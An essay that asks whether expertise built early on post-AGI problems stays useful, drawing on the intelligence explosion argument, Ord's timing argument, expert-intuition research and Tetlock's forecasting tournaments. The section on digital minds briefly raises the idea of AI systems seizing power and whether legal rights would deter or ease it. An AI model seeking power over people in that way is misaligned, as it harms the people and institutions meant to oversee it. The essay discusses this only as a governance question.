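# Does expertise on problems that have not yet arrived stay useful when they do?

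## What would early expertise be for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A small number of researchers already specialise in post-AGI problems, which they expect to arise only after AGI exists, such as who may own the resources of the solar system or whether a digital mind can hold property. Anyone who works on these problems now gets very little feedback on whether their judgements are right in time to learn from it. A tax lawyer finds out within a few years whether her advice held up, but a specialist in the rights of digital minds may have to wait until digital minds exist, and they may turn out quite unlike the ones the specialist pictured.

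The case for starting anyway usually begins with the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that can do research speeds up technological progress many times over. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year and AI research effort 25-fold a year or more, measuring AI effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total grows at roughly the AI's pace. Diminishing returns offset much of that growth, because later discoveries take more effort and researchers working in parallel hinder each other. On their model, a century of progress at recent rates fits into a decade if research effort rises about 600-fold over the ten years. To be safe, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment.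 Their conservative projection is ten-million-fold, so they think such a decade is more likely than not. That wide margin depends entirely on extending current trends in computing and software beyond anything yet observed.

If technological change sped up tenfold, people would not think and decide any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate its end, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier course. The decision window, which is the time between a problem becoming concrete and somebody deciding what to do about it, would shrink for many problems at once. That is a reason to want people who already know the subject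 when the window opens.

### Three problems for after AGI

Allocating resources in space is the most tangible problem on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and materials that are scarce here are abundant in asteroids and on other planets, so industry in space could eventually grow much larger than industry on Earth. A country or company that got there first might turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without military action. Beyond the solar system, the first allocation could be permanent, since a settled star system seems easier to defend than to attack. Some of this is already a matter for diplomats, since the last significant treaty is nearly 60 years old and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027. They suggest rules that would take effect only later, for example once the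 space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

The legal status of digital minds is harder to understand. Nobody knows what would make a non-biological system conscious, and familiar legal concepts fail when applied to beings that can branch into several copies. For example, it is unclear what counts as death for a mind that someone can restore from a saved file. One vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Giving AI systems rights to hold property, make contracts and sue could prevent serious harm and offer them an alternative to seizing power. But those rights might equally make seizing power easier, by giving the systems a stronger starting position.

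The time to agree on how to share power after AGI is before it arrives. Suppose the United States and China are both trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and neither knows who will succeed. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If so, both have reason to bind themselves in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same holds inside a country, where nearly everyone can agree today that no tiny group should take over the government, but where that agreement will weaken as it becomes clearer who might be in the group.

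These problems call for expertise at different times. A specialist in power-sharing can use her knowledge only before AGI, under conditions roughly like today's. A specialist in digital minds is mostly storing knowledge for later. Space involves both, because a treaty in the next few years would draw on today's expertise directly and also set precedents for cases nobody has seen yet. The worry that expertise will go out of date applies only to the knowledge stored for later.

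### Subject knowledge and general assets

Someone who spends ten years on space resources will know the existing treaty, the disputes over it, and the physics and economics of launch. This is subject knowledge, meaning the facts, concepts, models and literature about one problem. With luck, she will also have become a better judge of arguments, made contacts in several foreign ministries, earned a good reputation, and perhaps lived through a diplomatic crisis. These are general assets, which she can use on any problem.

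Transfer is using what was learned in one setting in another. It is called near when the settings are alike and far when they are not. For subject knowledge, the two settings are the problem as the specialist imagined it and the problem as it arrives. A natural measure is the survival share, the fraction of her earlier knowledge that still holds on arrival. This share could be low even if the problem keeps its name, for example because a new treaty has replaced the old one and robots have transformed the economics.

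General assets have to carry over from one problem to another, and they can fail in more varied ways. Contacts leave office, and a reputation among space lawyers may count for little with the people who run AI companies. Judgement is perhaps the asset people most readily assume transfers, but psychologists can test that assumption.

### How much value early work loses

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argues for holding back on specific research into existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. He observes that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most critical risk, that she had worked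 on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

He offers no derivation, but it is easy to see how one could reach a figure like his. Suppose, for illustration, that an early researcher has a 50% chance of each of three things: that she picked the right risk, that she picked the right approach to it, and that nobody else would have done the work. Suppose also that better tools will later halve the effort. If these factors are independent, her work is worth a sixteenth as much as that of a later researcher who can be sure of all three. If all four factors are 80% instead of 50%, her work is worth about 41% as much. So one can accept the mechanism and still doubt that the figure is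 a tenth.

Other kinds of work also gain from coming early. Correcting a movement's direction is more valuable the sooner it happens. So is self-improvement, in which Ord includes education, better time management and political influence, provided that the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep. Growth compounds, and he thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people could yield a hundred hours of labour later. Nearsightedness matters little for general-purpose resources, since their owners can apply them to whatever the problem turns out to be. He suggests a tenfold gain in value for growth and better direction, which is again a plausible figure rather than a measured one.

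Ord makes substantial caveats. Some research has to begin early because it consists of many steps that must be done in sequence, though he is least certain of this factor. Some early specialist work is necessary to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Early research can also make a subject academically respectable, or give a young movement something to raise money for. In these last cases Ord values the research for its effects on direction, skill and growth. Within days of the essay's appearance on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, a reader replied that concrete research can teach things that no amount of abstract theorising would. If so, doing specific research is itself a form of self-improvement, and by Ord's reasoning some of it should be done early.

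The discount should also shrink as the date approaches. In 2014 Ord used a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate for when the chance of roughly human-level AI would reach 50% was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the sample, and he concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for AI with transformative effects and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He is still wary of approaches that fit the specifics of today's world, and still recommends founding research fields and training promising students. But he adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later. That raises the value of direct work now, in some cases by enough to outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

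On 16 January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts for the EA Forum, featured Ord's 2014 essay again and asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly in the decade since. He attached a poll on part of that question, asking whether the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One reader leaned towards yes, arguing that the movement lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, but hesitated to second-guess what had been a marked success. Another thought more investment in growth might have been worth it. These opinions are weak evidence of how the decade would have gone with a different allocation. The poll also doesn't fully capture Ord's distinction, because a community can grow by recruiting specialists.

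### Plans fail, planners learn

Allan Dafoe, who helped found the field of AI governance, models the effect of research in two stages in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020). Research creates assets, and those assets later help a general, a chief executive or a head of state make a decision well. On what he calls the product model, the asset that matters is a written answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because everyone knew what the result was for. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from the growth of a field and of the people in it, with their insight, expertise, connections and authority. Dafoe estimates that most of the value of AI governance research, perhaps 80%, comes from assets other than the written product. For AI safety, he gives the product a larger share, though still less than half.

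Dafoe's main example is the international control of AI. The strength of governments, the nature of the danger and the state of the technology could vary so much that he thinks any plan drafted many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail. He points to how much the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945–46 depended on particular circumstances. He still thinks it is worthwhile to try drafting a plan. He reports that reading, research and conversation about the problem have taught him many lessons that he finds hard to put in writing but can apply when a particular situation comes up. This is one expert's account of his own mind, and others can't easily check lessons that he struggles to write down. The 80% is likewise an estimate without a calculation behind it.

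Dafoe's 80% covers everything except the written product, so it isn't all general assets. It includes researchers' competence on the relevant issues, which is a form of subject knowledge. If that competence makes up most of the 80%, the survival share matters a great deal to his view too. He also thinks that the best way to build a field may still be to concentrate on good written products, much as governments award research grants on merit and count on wider benefits to follow. He expects the product model to fit better as a problem becomes clearer and requires a written solution, the extreme case being the constitution of an important new institution. He and Ord largely agree on this timing.

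### How long people take to learn

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a difficulty for that timetable. If people are still in charge after superintelligence, they will be making hugely important decisions that depend partly on what they already know and believe, and their knowledge may not adapt fast enough once events accelerate. How well they keep up could depend on whether they have already learned the background. (Whether they could leave the problem to AI instead is a separate question.) Postponing specific work is good advice only if people will have time to do it later.

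The case for waiting rests on how hard a distant problem is to foresee, which depends on how much will change before it arrives, while the case against waiting rests on how many years people need to prepare. At ordinary rates of progress, more change also means more years to prepare. But if a century of change took ten years, a problem at the end of that decade would be about as hard to foresee now as one a hundred years away at the usual pace, and people would still have only ten years to prepare for it. The prospect of an intelligence explosion therefore strengthens both cases.

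MacAskill and Moorhouse want at least some people to have deep knowledge of each challenge. They would mostly leave nanotechnology until later, but they still want some specialists in it because its dynamics could affect other problems. They argue only that specialists could work out sooner how much a challenge matters and what, if anything, to do about it now. In Ord's terms, this is course setting, which he exempts from his discount. But their wish for early training is in some tension with their warning that most future technologies may be ones nobody has imagined, and that conceptual breakthroughs could overturn how people think about the rest of the list. A minister who trained early might therefore have learned the wrong background.

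### How much specific study makes an adaptable person?

The three positions largely agree on the kind of person needed. Ord favours flexible resources, Dafoe wants adaptable expertise across a wide range of global issues, and MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for decision-makers who are knowledgeable and quick to adapt. None of them expects a finished blueprint to survive. They disagree about how much specific study it takes to produce such people. In his 2014 essay, Ord would have careers shift from building movements and general resources towards specialist work as the danger nears. Dafoe thinks researchers acquire much of their competence by trying to solve a definite problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse would have a few people study each problem in depth now, in case there is no time later.

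Ord has since given an example that favours depth. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear-capable bomber fleets, and that somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see it. Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. That may be true, but whoever thought of this one had real bombers to work with and a real adversary to satisfy, and a specialist in digital minds has nothing comparable yet.

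The disagreement would be easier to settle with evidence on whether early expertise meets Ord's condition for self-improvement, that it should last and need little upkeep. A year spent studying the law of space resources meets the condition if most of what the researcher learned still holds when the problem arrives, or if the habits of mind they formed work on other problems. If neither is true, the year was specific research done too soon.

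## Can expertise form where nothing gives feedback?

Whether early expertise lasts matters only if people can acquire it. Long experience makes some people much better judges of their subject and leaves others merely more confident. Psychologists largely agree on what makes the difference, and the best-known account is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying how well experienced professionals decide by intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree, but after several years of joint work they reported that they agreed on most of the important issues.

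### Intuition as recognition

They adopt a definition from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight, so a good move occurs to them before they have calculated anything. Fire commanders usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if they see no problem.

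Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how, so researchers took them back through particular cases and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on experience with adult patients would have misread them. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

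If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must have validity, meaning that observable cues are reliably linked to what happens next. People must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. An environment can be valid even if luck affects the outcomes. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but skill still improves their results.

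In Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. Kahneman and Klein therefore conclude that long-range political forecasts, like predictions of individual share prices, are made in an environment with close to zero validity.

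When a skyscraper has unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel, the firefighters inside have never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves, even though its physics is regular enough to learn.

Post-AGI problems clearly offer no chance to learn from outcomes. It is harder to say whether they also lack validity. Somebody who understood the underlying regularities could prepare for them if they resemble the damaged skyscraper, but extra years of study would add little if they are more like the political history of a century. Statistical formulas often beat human judges when cues are weak, because a formula applies them consistently, but building one takes a body of similar past cases, which post-AGI problems don't have.

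Specialists can't judge whether their expertise is real by how confident they feel. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he knew each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling remained. Confidence depends largely on how well a person's information fits together, so weak evidence can produce strong conviction if it is repetitive. Someone who has spent years working out a detailed scenario for the arrival of digital minds will have made its parts consistent with one another, so it will feel like knowledge whether or not it is any good.

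### Expert at one task and not at the next

Research on experts used to look contradictory. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict to which experts researchers had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields like physics, where the thing being judged stays the same.

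Kahneman and Klein reproduce his two lists of professions. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience to learn from, good feedback and stable subject matter. On that basis, a specialist in power-sharing after AGI looks most like an intelligence analyst, which is a reason to doubt that such a specialist can develop real expertise.

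But expertise also varies within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters have more difficulty predicting hail than temperature or precipitation. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reported that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

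Fractionated expertise also helps explain overconfidence. Professionals often get ample feedback on their short-term judgements but late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. The confidence they earn on short-term tasks then carries over to long-term ones. Klein observes, however, that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and that such people tend to work in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Specialists in post-AGI problems have none of these to show them where their competence ends.

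### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also mislead. A physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century became known for feeling patients' tongues and diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He was always right, because he didn't wash his hands and was carrying the infection from one patient to the next. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful.

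Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, later made the distinction more exact. They separate the setting in which people learn from the target setting in which they use what they learned. Their example is a manager who has seen how past recruits' test scores related to their performance, and who now uses the test to choose new ones. The environment is kind if the two settings match exactly, or if they differ only by random error. It is wicked if they differ systematically, which can happen in four ways:

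- The learning setting leaves out part of the target. The manager never finds out how low scorers would have performed, because the firm didn't hire them.
- The target has shrunk to part of the learning setting. The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed.
- The two settings overlap only in part. For example, the firm gives its chosen recruits excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is.
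- The two settings have nothing in common, as when the manager judges applicants by their looks and looks have no bearing on the job.

More experience may not help with a systematic mismatch, because it brings more of the same unrepresentative cases. People also tend to assume that the setting they learned in matches the one they face, unless they have reason not to. Hogarth and colleagues count predictions beyond the range of past data as a case of systematic mismatch, and most claims about life after AGI are predictions of that kind. The researchers make an exception for environments that change in a way people can learn, such as the seasons, which anyone who has lived through a few years can anticipate.

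### What theory adds

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reason explicitly about things they have never seen. Astronomers can predict when a future eclipse will darken a particular town because their theory has passed tests on many other events and connects those events to the eclipse. In Hogarth's terms, a tested theory shows which elements of the learning setting will still be present in the target setting.

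Experts also don't each have to learn the theory from personal experience. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that groups accumulate knowledge that no individual could gather alone. Medical students learn from thousands of earlier studies before they treat anyone. Such knowledge is especially useful in difficult cases. When symptoms are complex, kidney specialists rely on basic science more than medical students do.

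So a lack of direct feedback doesn't by itself rule out expertise on post-AGI problems, but that expertise has to rest on theory that people have tested elsewhere. The three examples from the previous section differ a lot in how much tested theory they have. Orbital mechanics will work after AGI as it does now. Theories of bargaining have faced some tests, but on humans who could not overpower everyone else. Theories of consciousness still compete, and researchers don't agree on what would decide between them in a machine.

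Explicit reasoning doesn't eliminate intuition. People still have to decide which considerations belong in the argument and how plausible each premise is. When no theory answers those questions, they rely on what seems right to them, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition apply again.

### What could stand in for feedback?

Precursor cases are probably the best substitute for feedback, because they bring in new information from the world. A dispute over a contract made by today's AI software could show that a legal scholar has misread how judges think about agency. A small quarrel over lunar resources could show which governments care about them. Precursors can correct mistakes about facts and mechanisms that already exist, but they can't show whether the same mechanisms will still dominate when the stakes are a million times larger.

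Simulations allow more practice. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched the outcomes of a random process one after another and then estimated probabilities. They did quite well on problems that people usually get wrong, and they were confident in their answers. The experimenters knew the true process because they had specified it, whereas the designers of a war game about superintelligence have to guess how the real situation would work. If they wrongly assume that a country could hide its lead in AI, the players will learn the mistake thoroughly and gain confidence from the practice. Flight simulators largely avoid this problem because engineers can compare them with real aircraft.

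A case from finance shows the danger of relying on models that nobody has checked against the conditions that matter. Larrick and Feiler describe how the industry adopted an elegant formula for estimating how correlated the risks of different investments were. The formula left out the way mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell.

Proofs give the clearest feedback, but only on whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the earlier example, two rivals might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power to a 20% chance of all of it. Let u(x) be the value a government places on a share x, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The government prefers the guarantee if u(0.2) is greater than 0.2, which is true whenever each additional bit of power is worth less to it than the last. If u(x) is the square root of x, a 20% share is worth about 0.45, and the government would take any guaranteed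 share above 4% over the gamble. If u(x) is x squared, a 20% share is worth only 0.04, and the government will gamble. These results are certain, but they don't establish which function describes an actual government.

Adversarial review can also catch some errors in the premises. *Expert Status and Performance* describes workshops in which scientific experts made estimates, listened to one another, cross-examined each other's reasoning and data, and then estimated again. Their average performance improved substantially. After discussion, the average of a group's independent estimates was generally at least as good as the estimate of its best-regarded member, and often much better.

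Klein's premortem method goes further in inviting criticism. Members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why, which brings out doubts they had kept to themselves. Neither method helps if everyone involved shares the mistake. A reviewer may notice that the specialist has forgotten a treaty, but can't correct a wrong assumption about how digital minds behave, because no reviewer knows that either.

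Analysts can also test the specialist instead of the claim. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes doing this with seed questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. An expert's score on these questions is a proxy for how far to trust their other answers. It would be sensible to test specialists in post-AGI problems this way, which would at least expose people who are careless or wildly overconfident. But because expertise is fractionated, a good record on questions about next year's launch costs is weak evidence of good judgement about property rights in other star systems.

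### Taking the three problems apart

A specialist in space resources gets a fair amount of feedback today. She can see whether other governments object when one licenses a mining company, and engineers can check her assumptions about launch costs. She will also soon see whether major new agreements are reached by around 2027, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

Nothing comparable can test rules that would take effect only once the space economy had grown large. The existing treaty's record may even mislead her, because so far nobody has had much to gain by breaking it. In Hogarth's terms, the setting she learns in leaves out the cases she most needs to see.

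Negotiators who work on power-sharing may learn within months what the other side will accept, and within some years whether it keeps its word. Much of this skill should apply directly, because they would strike their bargain before AGI arrives. But they can't learn from present treaties whether a promise would bind a party that no longer had anything to fear from breaking it, since most treaties are between states that can still retaliate in some way. A diplomat could therefore be excellent at reaching agreements and have no special skill at judging whether a power-sharing agreement would hold, much as a financial analyst can understand a firm and be unable to predict its share price. The diplomat's successes in negotiation would make this gap hard for her to notice.

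Feedback is even harder to get on questions about digital minds. Scientists who study consciousness can predict whether a person will notice a faint image, for example, and then ask the person. That check depends on trusting people's reports of their own experience. It is much less useful for an AI system that learned to talk from human writing, because the system might describe experiences whether or not it had any.

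Legal questions get somewhat more feedback. Lawyers already know a lot about how courts treat companies, which can own property and sue without being human, and rulings on AI systems will add to that knowledge. These rulings will show what judges do, but not whether they are right. If the just ruling depends on whether an AI system can suffer, waiting for AGI would not provide that feedback, because people may never find out whether such systems suffer.

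### Approval from colleagues

When a researcher works on one of these problems, colleagues praise her papers, cite her and invite her to speak. Their approval is fairly quick, frequent and easy to understand, as good feedback should be, but it doesn't necessarily depend on whether she is right. Larrick and Feiler illustrate this with an imaginary astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions have nothing to do with reality.

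Colleagues' opinions can be good evidence of expertise in some fields, and Klein and like-minded researchers often identify experts by asking their peers. Firefighters may say that a blaze would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there, and their opinion is worth hearing because they have seen many fires and how each one ended. People who study digital minds have no such outcomes to draw on when they judge their colleagues.

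Even where experts' judgments can be checked against outcomes, reputation can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the workshops behind *Expert Status and Performance*, experts' ratings of one another closely followed qualifications, track record and experience, but these often failed to predict who was accurate. Every group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but only testing could identify them.

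Some evidence points the other way. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 participants in a study of natural resource management. Academic title, age and experience of giving expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef made no clear difference to their performance. But those who had published at least one technical report or reviewed paper were somewhat better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. Publication may therefore be some sign of competence, at least in a field where evidence can show that published claims are wrong.

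Outsiders have the related problem of deciding whom to believe. *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020) calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise to recognise an expert in it. This happens when non-experts cannot test for expertise themselves and the field has no link to another field that offers a test. Space law is not an island, since it connects to engineering and ordinary diplomacy, but the study of digital minds' moral status is much closer to being one.

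People who fund work on an island have to rely on advice from those already there. If the advisers favour researchers who share their assumptions, the field will fill with people who agree. Newcomers may then take the agreement as evidence for the assumptions, even though the field's own hiring produced it. The typhoid doctor confirmed his diagnoses in much the same way. Ten specialists who learned the subject from the same few papers and from one another provide far less evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

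Regularly testing what can be tested would help specialists in such a field avoid overrating their expertise. People who get no feedback can greatly overrate their own performance, but Larrick and Feiler report that people rate themselves more modestly when they expect prompt and accurate results. A specialist in space resources could publish her predictions for the next round of treaty talks and let others score them. If she did well several times, diplomats would have good reason to consult her about the following round, though still little reason to trust her views on who should own the stars.

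## Who judges unprecedented events better, specialists or skilled generalists?

Anyone who wants to score a specialist's predictions needs her to state them as probabilities, and then needs a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 90% gets:

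- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens
- (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%. The scoring rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², so any gap between f and p makes it worse. For example, a forecaster who thinks a treaty has a 70% chance of passing can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

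Over many questions, the average score reflects both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. If 12% of a group of countries will acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who says 12% for each is perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't helped anyone decide which countries to watch.

With such scores, researchers can compare specialists' knowledge of a subject with a general asset, judgement, in people who lack that knowledge.

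### Experts inside and outside their fields

Tetlock made the best-known comparison in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years he collected forecasts from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio programme about the book. On each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives two examples: whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) counts about 29,000 predictions and the radio programme more than 82,000, probably because the first counted questions and the second counted each of the three outcomes.

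The experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields, mostly about events one to five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, summarised the results. Experts working inside their fields struggled to do better than experts from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that simply projected past rates forward. Everyone was less accurate about events further in the future.

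Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did in his study. They say it never showed that experts were no better than chance, though people often take it to mean that experts are useless. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that the experts were bad, other people were worse, and simple algorithms were better than both.

Tetlock's comparison of specialists with experts from other fields is his most useful evidence on whether expertise transfers. Suppose one person has studied Brazil for 20 years, another has studied Poland, and both forecast Brazilian politics. They have similar education and similar practice in thinking about governments, so any difference in their accuracy should come mostly from knowledge of Brazil. Tetlock found that such differences were small. This result fits the view that specialised study teaches little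 of use anywhere, but it also fits the view that specialised study teaches a lot that is useful elsewhere. The Poland expert knows how coalitions collapse and how finance ministers behave in a currency crisis, and she may have learned this by studying Poland.

According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, experts with a strong need for closure, meaning a preference for settled answers, were especially likely to exaggerate how far they had beaten chance on long-range forecasts in their own field. Specialists in post-AGI problems mainly produce forecasts of this kind.

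### Predicting an event and handling it

One could object that the job of specialists is to help handle events, not to predict them. Tetlock and colleagues point out that structural engineers can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill. If the house starts to move, the owner will still want an engineer there, even one who got the year wrong. Likewise, a court that has to decide next week whether an AI system can own a patent needs somebody who knows the law, even if that person didn't foresee the case.

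This seems correct, and it limits what forecasting scores can show. But the scores are still relevant, because handling an event means choosing among options, which requires predicting where each would lead. A government considering property rights for AI systems, for example, will want to know whether the systems would use their income to buy more computing power. A specialist who knows property law well but predicts badly may give bad advice on this.

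Such predictions are easier in some ways than the ones Tetlock asked for, because they cover weeks or months instead of years and new information keeps coming in. Someone who did poorly at forecasting an election five years ahead might do well at forecasting how a parliament will react to a bill already before it. So a specialist's long-range record is a reason to trust or distrust her predictions of distant events, but a much weaker reason to involve or exclude her once those events happen. It also doesn't measure her ability to draft a treaty.

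### Skill that lasts from one year to the next

Tetlock's next large project, the Good Judgment Project, tested shorter-term forecasts. It won a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015, in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. The team used its entry to run a series of experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which included 199 questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days. More than 2,000 people took part in the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, but the researchers didn't choose them for knowledge of any particular country or subject.

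At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. If the 60 had just been lucky, their scores on the second year's questions should have moved back towards the average, but they moved further ahead. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that superforecasters avoided this return to the average two years in a row.

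The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month. The project's version of the score also counts the squared error on the event not happening, so its scores are twice as large as those above and run from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
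| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. If something similar held for post-AGI problems, their skill would be most useful when a government had to decide quickly, because it could get a good judgement before much evidence was available.

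Part of the superforecasters' lead came from teamwork and effort rather than personal skill. They could talk to one another, and the researchers found that working in a team improves accuracy. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. A superforecaster working alone, on one problem among many and without a leader board, might have a smaller advantage.

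A training module of about 45 minutes improved forecasts modestly. It taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed all four years of the tournament. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were better than the control group's by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. In the third year, for example, the trained group averaged 0.32 and the control group 0.34. That is a good improvement for less than an hour of training, but it is far smaller than the gap between superforecasters and everyone else, which suggests that most of that gap came from selection, teamwork and effort.

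A previous year in the tournament did not by itself make forecasters significantly more accurate, even though they could see their scores. But in three of the four years, people who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. Numeracy and scores on a test of whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer were among the most consistent predictors of accuracy. Forecasters may therefore have had some of their good judgement before they joined, and part of what looks like a learned skill may be an ability that study could not have given them.

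### What the skill depends on

In the third year, the researchers added a short lesson in political science. Forecasters were taught to identify the powerful players and their preferences, and to consider the norms of institutions, other people's perspectives and the chance of freak accidents. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain each forecast. The probabilistic principles were associated with greater accuracy, but the political ones weren't. Forecasts were most accurate when people explained them by comparing the event with a class of similar past events.

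Forecasters chose which principles to cite, so this wasn't a controlled comparison of the two lessons. They may have turned to politics when a question was hard. Four short principles about politics are also a poor substitute for ten years of studying it. Still, the result suggests why the skill works on so many subjects. A person can count how often leaders resign, missile tests go ahead or ceasefires hold without being an expert on any of them.

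Past cases are much harder to count for a post-AGI problem. Someone estimating the chance that a country will give AI systems legal personhood within ten years of AGI could compare them with companies, with slaves after emancipation or with animals. These comparisons would give very different answers. Choosing between them requires a view about what AI systems are like, so a generalist needs to consult a specialist or become one.

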